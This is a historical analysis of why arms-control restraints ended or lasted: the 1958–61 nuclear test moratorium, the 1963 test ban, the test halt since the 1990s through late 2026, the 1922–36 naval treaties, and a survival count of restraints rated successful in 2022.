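The Geneva negotiators came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. Their plan would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, along with larger underground tests, and placed a further moratorium on the small underground tests that were hardest to detect. The leaders were due to meet in Paris in May, and still had to decide how many inspections each country would accept and how long that moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

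President John F. Kennedy took over the negotiations in 1961. That summer a crisis developed over West Berlin, a Western-occupied enclave in communist East Germany. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the changed international situation and the French tests. It carried out the first of these tests on 1 September.

The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons, more than three thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the most powerful human-made explosion. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961 and atmospheric testing on 25 April 1962. According to Burr and Montford, the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

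### Why the halt was easy to leave

The negotiators spent most of their time on inspections, although the moratorium itself included none. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each inspection and wanted the host country to provide most of the staff at the control posts.

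The Soviet Union later dropped the veto, but by then new American data suggested that the Geneva experts had been far too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. Those data later proved wrong. Critics also worked out ways to cheat, such as exploding a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock, a technique called decoupling. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because even some risk of detection would discourage cheating. But conservative Republicans in the Senate, which had to approve any treaty, demanded an ironclad one.

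The United States thus observed the moratorium for almost three years with no agreed verification while rejecting a treaty whose verification seemed inadequate. This was less inconsistent than it sounds, because a government that suspects cheating can end a voluntary halt at once, while leaving a treaty takes longer and attracts more blame. This makes governments more willing to enter a voluntary halt, but it also makes the halt easier to abandon.

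Leaving the moratorium first also brought an advantage. Designers on both sides could keep designing new weapons but could not test them, so whichever side resumed first could try out its accumulated designs while the other prepared. The American laboratories had kept working, but an atmospheric series also needed ships, aircraft and a Pacific test site, and the United States took almost eight months to begin one. During that time the Soviet Union completed its largest series so far.

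This gave each government a reason to prepare even if it hoped the moratorium would last. Neither could easily tell whether the other was preparing as a precaution or had already decided to resume testing. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the negotiations, describe a constant American fear that the Soviet Union would achieve a technological breakthrough and exploit it. Supporters of new weapons could cite the need to stay ahead without showing that the weapons were valuable in themselves.

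### Rival explanations

The Soviet Union had military reasons to resume testing. Between 1951 and 1958 the United States had conducted 188 tests and the Soviet Union 82. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered the country's relative weakness, and Burr and Montford report that the Soviet military was pressing for an end to the moratorium. But the Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories were pressing for the same thing. The Soviet Union had also been behind in 1959 and 1960, when it did not test, so military need does more to explain why it might want to test than why it resumed when it did.

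The Berlin crisis explains the timing better. The Soviet Union resumed testing less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Relations with the West were by then so bad that Khrushchev had little goodwill left to lose, and testing enormous bombs could serve as a threat. But he had already made the decision by 10 July, when, according to a memoir by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, he told Soviet weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Khrushchev had confronted Kennedy over Berlin in June, so the crisis may have influenced the decision, but the events of August can't have prompted it.

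Sakharov also confirms that the Soviet Union prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. Preparation made a surprise resumption possible, but it does not explain why Khrushchev wanted one, because a government only guarding against an American resumption would also have prepared. The French tests are a weak explanation too, because the Soviet Union did not resume testing until more than 18 months after the first of them.

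The moratorium's legal form mainly affected how it ended. The Soviet Union broke no treaty when it resumed testing, and the United States had already declared itself free to do the same. The 1963 treaty requires a withdrawing party to give three months' notice. A similar requirement would have deprived Khrushchev of most of the surprise and given the other parties time to object or prepare. But the lack of a legal obligation did not cause the moratorium to end, since the United States had none after December 1959 and still refrained from testing. Determining whether binding restraints generally last longer would require a wider set of cases.

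The most plausible account is that the American and Soviet militaries wanted to test throughout the moratorium, and that in the summer of 1961 Khrushchev concluded that testing would now do little political damage. Nothing in the moratorium increased that damage or slowed the resumption. Kennedy drew a broader lesson, declaring in March 1962, when he announced the return to atmospheric testing, that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

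### What changed in 1963

The treaty that followed had no inspections either. Negotiators had spent two more years trying to agree on them for a comprehensive ban. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union normally offered three, then refused any in late 1961, and by the end of 1962 was hinting at two or three again. Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five, but the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and Khrushchev regarded them as spies. Proposals that never became agreements show more clearly why governments resist inspection so strongly.

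The negotiators eventually agreed on a limited ban by leaving out the tests that had caused the dispute. Eisenhower had suggested this during the moratorium, in his April 1959 *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959). If the Soviet Union would not accept inspections, the parties could begin by banning tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, which would not require automatic on-site inspection. The United States proposed a limited ban again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963.

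The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments keener to reduce the danger of war. Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China, which was developing its own bomb. In June 1963 he gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised, and in July negotiators in Moscow agreed on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

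The treaty mostly covered tests that other countries could detect from outside. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect far from the test site. Underground explosions, the ones most easily confused with earthquakes, remained legal, so a suspicious tremor in Siberia no longer had to lead to an accusation of cheating.

The narrower ban also let the armed forces keep most of what they wanted. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing vigorously in all environments. They accepted the treaty once Kennedy agreed to their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The weapons laboratories could then test new designs without waiting for the ban to end.

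Testing became more frequent after the treaty was signed. Governments carried out 499 tests in the 18 years before the signing, or about 28 a year, and 436 in the following decade, or about 44 a year. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which the public cared about most, but placed few limits on weapons development. In Downs and colleagues' terms, it was a deep health measure but a shallow arms control agreement. It therefore doesn't show that rivals can stop developing a weapon they want.

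The treaty also survived the kinds of pressure blamed for the 1961 collapse. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not follow them. Later superpower crises did not end the treaty either. Political crises and tests by outsiders are therefore not enough to end a test ban, although they may matter more when the parties have no other way to test.

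The legal form, the scope and the ease of detection all changed together, and relations between the leaders had improved. My comparison of one failure with one success therefore cannot show which change did most to make the treaty last.

 

### The halt since the 1990s

The third case is more like the failed moratorium than the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991. The United States last tested in September 1992. Congress then imposed a halt, which President Bill Clinton extended. France and China stopped in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature.

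The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. By late August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine of the 44 whose ratification is still needed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

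| | Moratorium of 1958–61 | Treaty of 1963 | Halt since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate declarations | Treaty in force | Separate declarations and a treaty not in force |
| Tests covered | All | All except underground | All |
| On-site inspections | None | None | None unless the CTBT enters into force |
| Main substitute for banned tests | Laboratory work | Underground tests | Computer simulation and subcritical experiments |
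| Duration | 34 months | 63 years so far | About 30 years so far |

Kennedy's rule against uninspected moratoriums would have ruled out the present halt, which has lasted about ten times as long as the 1958–61 moratorium that prompted the rule. Generalising from a single failure can mislead as badly as generalising from survivors. It is no safer to conclude from the present halt that informal halts are durable, because two others also ended. The Soviet Union's unilateral halt of March 1958 lasted six months, and one that Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 ended in February 1987 because the United States had kept testing.

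Part of the explanation is that the major powers now need tests less. In *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes testing, Spaulding (2026) argues that laboratory experiments and computing have made full-scale tests largely unnecessary. In subcritical experiments, for example, scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that neither the CTBT nor the American moratorium forbids these experiments.

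These tools cannot fully explain why the halt began, because the United States developed many of them in response to it. Clinton set the policy of maintaining the arsenal without explosions in 1993, a year after the last test. The halt led to investment in substitutes for testing, which then made the halt easier to keep. The 1958–61 moratorium was never planned to last more than a year, so it gave governments little reason to invest in substitutes.

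The countries that tested most also have a reason to stop, because if everyone resumed, China could learn much that the United States and Russia already know. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese. This explains American and Russian restraint better than China's. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, agrees that China has the most to gain, but considers it extremely unlikely that China would test first while the other two hold back.

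Monitoring has also improved. In the speech *High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly*, Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network, describes 308 certified facilities that can detect explosions down to about 500 tons of TNT, a tenth of the five-kiloton level the Geneva experts discussed for underground tests. Floyd counts fewer than 12 announced tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. North Korea carried out the most recent in September 2017, and in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a known nuclear explosion since testing began.

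### Where the halt stood in late 2026

In late October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to prepare options for resuming Russian tests. His spokesman said Russia remained committed to its moratorium but would follow if the United States tested.

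The dispute then turned to explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide others. China called the allegations outright lies. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day in 2020, 12 seconds apart, but Floyd said the data could not establish their cause. According to the Hoover Institution, an ordinary underground nuclear explosion of only about 10 to 20 tons would have produced the signal that American officials described.

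The CTBT allows on-site inspections that could help settle such a dispute, but only after it enters into force. The governments may also disagree about what they have promised. The United States interprets its moratorium as a ban on any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, while Russia and China have not publicly defined what theirs forbid. American officials have for years accused Russia of violating the US standard.

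American officials made differing statements about nuclear testing during 2026. DiNanno told the Senate in March that Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, but that the government had not decided to resume testing (The Washington Times, 2026). In May, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that Wright saw no need for explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could order them for other reasons. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that by August another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, was defending preparations to resume.

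Russia continued to make its restraint conditional on American restraint. Taisiya Zakharova (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti that on 24 September the foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and recalled Putin's warning that Russia would respond to an American test. A week later, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment with conventional explosives. It was intended to improve the detection of muffled tests, a problem that had troubled negotiators in 1959 and was still unsolved.

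The halt was still in effect on 9 October. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. The association campaigns for the CTBT, but its description of the accusations agrees with Floyd's.

A conditional promise not to test depends on what each side believes the other is doing. If the United States will test when it thinks China has, and Russia will test when the United States does, a mistaken accusation could end the halt. But a government can keep its own halt in place even when another country tests, as Eisenhower did in November 1958. He knew that the Soviet Union was still testing, and the Soviet tests then stopped.

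A sudden return to full-scale testing may be harder now than in 1961. In the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*, Kimball estimated that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests. That delay would give opponents time to stop a resumption, but it could also give a rival with a test site ready a longer lead than the Soviet Union gained in 1961. Rusten reports that the United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes that would let them resume testing.

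### Failure or first step?

The moratorium collapsed by the definition used here, since the Soviet Union ended it while the United States and Britain were still seeking a permanent ban. It delayed testing, and much of the fallout came later, but it probably did not reduce the number of tests. The three powers had averaged about 40 tests a year between 1953 and 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union held none in 1959 or 1960 but more than 200 in 1961 and 1962, an average of over 50 a year over the four years.

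The moratorium can be seen as a step towards the 1963 test ban treaty because of the negotiations held during it. They showed that underground tests were the main obstacle to agreement, and during them the United States proposed an atmospheric ban, which the parties eventually adopted in a broader form. The burst of testing after the moratorium collapsed may also have helped by reviving public fear of fallout. But the talks continued after the moratorium ended, and the Cuban missile crisis changed the politics before they succeeded, so the treaty might have come about without the moratorium.

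If a researcher counts the moratorium and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a single effort to limit testing, the data will show a success and omit the moratorium's collapse. Recording them separately, as one failure and one success, is safer because when testing resumed in September 1961, nobody could know that a treaty would follow.

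## Why did the naval arms limits end in 1936?

The test moratorium of 1958–61 was improvised, and any party could leave it overnight. By contrast, five powers negotiated the naval limits of 1922–36 in detail, ratified them as a treaty and agreed that nobody could end them without two years' notice. The limits collapsed anyway, so a lack of binding terms cannot be the only reason that restraints fail.

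### What the Washington Treaty limited

After the First World War, three large navies were planning to grow. The US Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was building the huge battlecruiser *Hood*. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many that they already had and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio.

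The treaty that followed in February 1922, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from the series Foreign Relations of the United States, set these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
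| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

American, British and Japanese tonnage stood in a ratio of 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, although each country could have two of up to 33,000. The parties promised not to lay down new capital ships for ten years, with a few listed exceptions. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the United States gave up 13 capital ships under construction and two already launched.

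According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), Japanese naval staff had calculated that they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in their home waters, but the treaty gave them 60%. The navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japanese possessions such as Formosa, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sailing to fight Japan would therefore arrive weakened, with no strong forward base to supply it. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties treats this exchange as central to the bargain.

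The treaty provided for no inspections. Each government had to report the dimensions of its replacement ships and when it began and finished them, and the others could check these reports through spies and the press. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces because they could monitor battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Outsiders could not detect a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but the British Admiralty was confident that they would notice a large one. Inspections that prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Britain, for example, feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

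### How one party could end it for all

The Washington Treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless a party had given notice at least two years before that date. Any later notice would take effect after two years. The treaty therefore ended in 1936 because Japan gave notice, not because its term had run out.

One party's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all five. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, allows a country to withdraw while the others stay bound. If each of five parties had an independent 5% chance of giving notice in some period, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The rule mattered less in practice than this suggests, because Britain and the United States would probably not have kept their own totals fixed while Japan built freely.

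The clause prevented a surprise like the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961. It gave the other governments two years to prepare or negotiate and required a conference within a year of any notice, but it could not make the parties agree.

### The race in cruisers

The treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Admirals responded by ordering cruisers just below these limits, and a new arms race began, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*. This is substitution, in which the parties to a restraint shift their effort to something it does not limit. In the years after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

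The treaty still let navies build more cruisers, much as the 1963 test ban still let militaries test nuclear weapons underground. But each new cruiser threatened the other navies and cost money that the treaty was supposed to save, so governments soon wanted to limit cruisers as well.

Their first attempt failed. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The Americans wanted to extend the Washington ratio to smaller ships. The British wanted to keep 70 cruisers, and the two delegations clashed over the number, size and guns of each side's cruisers. Japan wanted a better ratio than 60%. Before the talks opened, an American admiral had threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

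Few people outside the conference were alarmed. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, scoffed at the quarrel over "silly little cruisers" and argued that economic circumstances did more than treaties to limit navies.

### The London Treaty and the fight in Japan

The stock market crash of October 1929 made saving money urgent, and the five powers met again in London in January 1930. This time politicians led the delegations and the admirals only advised them. The resulting treaty capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the three largest navies. It also extended the halt on building capital ships through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

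The Japanese cabinet had resolved to demand 70% of American strength both in these smaller ships overall and in heavy cruisers, the type with 8-inch guns. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese diplomat Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out a compromise. Japan would have 69.75% overall, but its heavy cruiser strength would eventually fall to little more than 60% of America's. Because the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, Japan would still have 72.2% of American strength in that type in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again. The compromise thus delayed the lowest ratio, which the Japanese navy liked least, until after the next conference.

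Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval general staff, opposed the deal and tried to appeal to the emperor. His supporters claimed that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces by overriding Kato. The opposition party and right-wing activists repeated the accusation, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi won with the support of the emperor, senior statesmen and public opinion, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Over the next few years Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

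### Japan's exit

Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan then left the League of Nations. In early 1934 the foreign minister, Koki Hirota, told parliament that he doubted whether it was rational to limit navies by ratios. Preliminary naval talks in London that autumn ended without agreement.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which would have made the step look less hostile, but none agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels", and denied that it intended to expand its navy. In the American reply, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed regret and offered to negotiate during the two years that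 remained.

At the second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all the major navies. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, described this as replacing 5:5:3 with either 3:3:3 or 5:5:5. Under the capital ship totals of 1922, 3:3:3 would have required Britain and the United States to scrap 210,000 tons each, or 40% of their allowance. A 5:5:5 ratio would have let Japan add 210,000 tons, enough for six battleships of the maximum size.

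The United States rejected both. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that equal navies would not make the countries equally secure, because security also depended on distance, coastline, bases and how many far-off possessions a country had to defend. Japan could concentrate its fleet near home, so parity would give it superiority there. He instead proposed proportional cuts for everyone, which would have kept the ratio.

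Compromise was difficult because the Japanese and American navies were planning for the same battle in the western Pacific. Any ratio that let Japan expect victory would make the United States expect defeat. American naval officers had complained that even the 1930 terms weakened their chances, while Kato's faction thought those terms gave Japan too little.

The Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. The *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement". Both treaties ended on 31 December, except for a section of the London Treaty that had no time limit and included its rules on submarine warfare.

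### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States stayed in London and signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. It abandoned limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carriers no more than 23,000. Each government also had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before construction began.

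The negotiators expected that Japan might not join, so they wrote the treaty to allow for exceptions to its limits. Battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington Treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March 1937. A broader provision, the escalator clause, applied if a power outside the treaty built or authorised ships that exceeded the limits. A party could then notify the others, consult them for three months and exceed the limits as far as its security required. The 1930 treaty also had an escalator clause. In that treaty's final year, Britain used the clause to keep old destroyers, and Japan used it to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines.

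Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that other governments had denounced the Washington Treaty for its rigidity, and that the new treaty might be "more enduring" because it was flexible. By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized ships. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, shows that on 5 February the three governments asked Japan for assurances that the reports were false. Japan declined to give any a week later.

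Britain, France and the United States still could not prove what Japan was building. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported that France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building ships of more than 35,000 tons. France feared that other European navies would follow if its partners exceeded the 35,000-ton limit. Britain and the United States went ahead, and on 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being.

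Their suspicions were correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Naval attachés in Tokyo had expected ships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram later published by the U.S. State Department. Outsiders could tell that Japan was building large ships but not how large. That uncertainty mattered far more under a treaty that limited only the size of each ship than under one that limited whole fleets.

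The parties used the escalator clause to raise one limit and kept the rest of the agreement, including the exchange of information. Without the clause, they would have had to either obey limits that Japan ignored or abandon the treaty. Germany, which had accepted similar limits in a separate agreement with Britain, signed a matching protocol on the day they raised the limit. But each use of the clause reduced the restraint that remained, and the Second World War ended the arrangement in 1939.

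### Weighing the explanations

Japan said it left because the ratio was unfair, and its navy minister welcomed the end of the treaties as freedom from an unjust restriction. Status clearly mattered. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, noted that Japanese newspapers insisted the country could not defend itself without parity while boasting that its navy could already beat the American one. But Japan had accepted the same ratio in 1922, so resentment alone cannot explain why it left twelve years later.

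**Japan's aims in East Asia** fit the timing better. The Washington conference also produced a treaty on China and a pact that replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, so the naval limits rested on a political settlement. The conquest of Manchuria broke that settlement. Once Japan's leaders expected the United States and Britain to oppose their expansion, a 60% fleet looked much more dangerous to them. Grew reported that some Japanese officers and nationalists hoped to dominate the region from China to the Dutch East Indies. But he was arguing for a larger American navy, so his despatch is better evidence of American fears than of a settled plan in Tokyo. Kanji Kato had also opposed the ratio since 1922, long before the army moved into Manchuria.

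Japan's old grievance became policy when opponents of the limits gained power at home. They had lost in 1922 and again in 1930, but by 1934 they controlled the navy, and after assassinations and coup plots few politicians dared to resist them. The limits had depended on particular leaders winning the domestic argument, and those leaders had lost power.

Governments also changed their views on the economics of military spending. In the 1920s they believed that cutting military budgets would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed to revive depressed economies. Grew predicted that Japan would not start an arms race because it could not afford one. The armed forces already took about 47% of the national budget, and the national debt was close to a year's national income. He also expected Japan to compromise once the United States had built its fleet up to the treaty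 limits. That second prediction was not tested, because Japan walked out before the Americans had finished building. But the cost of a race did not keep Japan in the treaty.

Britain and the United States had also become less committed to the limits, though both still wanted them to continue. President Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships, and both governments believed they could win an arms race. Neither sent its top leaders to the 1935 conference, although Britain had done so in 1930.

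Substitution, in the form of the cruiser race, helped end the treaties only indirectly, through politics. The 1930 agreement largely closed the gap in the limits. But to limit cruisers, the powers had to reopen the argument over the ratio, and the deal they reached gave Kato's faction the issue it organised around.

Aircraft and submarines cast doubt on the value of battleships, which would have been a reason to accept limits on building them. The longer range of new warships was a more serious problem for Japan. The 1922 bargain relied on the difficulty of crossing the Pacific without forward bases, and by the mid-1930s the United States was planning submarines and carriers with twice the range of earlier ones. This probably made the 60% ratio look worse to Japanese planners, although Japan's formal note did not mention it.

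There is little evidence that cheating caused the limits to collapse. The powers scrapped ships as the Washington Treaty required. Downs and colleagues called the treaty the arms control agreement with the most compliance problems, but Japan accused nobody of cheating when it gave notice that it would end the treaty. Japan didn't violate the limits by building the *Yamato* either, because they no longer applied to its battleships.

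The most plausible explanation is that Japan's aims changed and the people who had always rejected the ratio took charge of its navy. Better verification would not have helped much, because the other powers knew well in advance that Japan meant to leave.

### What the limits achieved

A restraint can be worthwhile even if it eventually ends. Scharre and Lamberth classify the naval treaties as unsuccessful in the long term but credit them with 14 years of limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, although they kept building up other forces. Scrapping ships under the 1922 agreement saved the United States alone hundreds of millions of dollars.

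It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. Before the conference met, Senator William Borah was already trying to stop American battleship building by cutting the navy's budget, so Congress might have cancelled some of the ships anyway. Churchill's view that economics was the real restraint also suggests the treaty mattered less. But governments seldom scrap ships they have already launched, and all three naval powers had ambitious programmes under way. The treaty probably did delay a battleship race, though by less than the full 14 years, and part of the money went into cruisers instead.

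Jacobson (1984) notes in *The Crisis in Arms Control* that critics accused the naval treaties of endangering international security. On this view, the limits left the democracies with weaker fleets when war came. But the treaties also restrained Japan, and they could not have been the only constraint on the United States Navy, because the country had not built up to its own limits by the early 1930s.

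### The view from 1930

In the summer of 1930, an observer had good reason to think the naval limits would last. They had been in place for eight years, had survived the failed talks at Geneva and had just been expanded to cover more ships. Time reported that 15,000 people cheered Japan's chief delegate at the port of Kobe when he came home from London, and that the emperor sent him a cask of sake.

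The naval limits also had features that people often credit for the success of surviving restraints. Few countries had to agree, the limits were clear numbers, outsiders could count the ships, and everyone saved money. By 1930, the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, had lasted 113 years and seemed to confirm the pattern. It too involved few parties and ships that were hard to hide. A study of the two agreements that year would have found the same advantages in both, and no sign that the naval limits would end six years later.

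The collapse shows only that these features do not guarantee a lasting restraint. They may still help states agree to one in the first place. The interwar powers limited battleships, which they could count from outside, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which were harder to count that way. Ease of checking may therefore have helped bring about the naval treaties without doing much to keep Japan in them.

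The fight in Tokyo was a warning sign, but it is easier to recognise as one in hindsight. American military leaders also resisted the 1963 test ban, but they later accepted it, and that treaty has lasted. Kato's faction never accepted the ratio, and in 1930 nobody could be sure that the faction would win.

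## What became of restraints that once looked permanent?

An observer in 1930 who expected the naval limits to last would have been wrong within six years. A researcher can find out how often such expectations fail by taking an old list of successful restraints and looking up what has happened to each one since. An old list includes restraints that have since ended, which a new list would leave out.

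### The 2022 list, four years on

Scharre and Lamberth ended their October 2022 survey with a table of 44 attempts at arms control and a verdict on each. They rated 18 of the 25 that date from the Cold War or later "successful" or "generally successful, with some exceptions", but noted that one of the 18, the tacit restraint on anti-satellite weapons, was under threat. Of the other seven, three were treaties that had already collapsed and four were restraints they rated lower.

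We can sort the 18 successes by what has happened to them since. A restraint has ended if its limits no longer bind the main parties. It has weakened if a member has left, a party has revoked its ratification, or a government or international body has made a serious new accusation of a breach. Otherwise it counts as intact.

| Status in late 2026 | Number | Subject of the restraint |
|---|---|---|
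| Intact | 11 | Weapons in Antarctica; weapons of mass destruction in space; weapons on the Moon; nuclear-free zones; nuclear weapons on the seabed; biological weapons; environmental modification; neutron bombs; fragments that X-rays cannot detect; exports covered by the Australia Group; blinding lasers |
| Weakened | 6 | Nuclear tests; the spread of nuclear weapons; anti-satellite weapons; chemical weapons; land mines; cluster munitions |
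| Ended | 1 | Numbers of US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons |

Russia revoked its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was breaching its Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of putting a probable anti-satellite weapon into orbit and of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, and Russia denied both. The conventions on land mines and cluster munitions lost members. "Intact" is the least certain label, because it means only that no departures or breaches have been reported, and few of the 11 restraints with that label have inspectors who would notice a breach.

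One of 18 restraints ended over four years, a hazard rate of about 1.4% a year. At that rate, a restraint would have a 65% chance of lasting another 30 years. But an estimate based on a single ending is very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be below 0.1% or as high as 7%, and at 7% only about one restraint in nine would survive those 30 years.

Starting the count in 2022 also makes the restraints look more durable, because it leaves out three treaties that had already collapsed. A list fixed in January 2000 would have included those three but not the cluster munitions convention, which did not yet exist, for a total of 20. Four of the 20 had ended by late 2026. The true number may be higher, because the 2000 list is reconstructed from a table made in 2022 and would miss any restraint that had failed and been forgotten by then.

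### Limits between rivals

All four endings involved limits on major weapons that rival powers already had or were building.

The **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Without effective defences, neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation, and neither needed extra missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors. It survived a serious violation by the Soviet Union, which admitted in 1989 that its large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the treaty.

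In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire a few missiles. None of those groups or states was a party to the treaty. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

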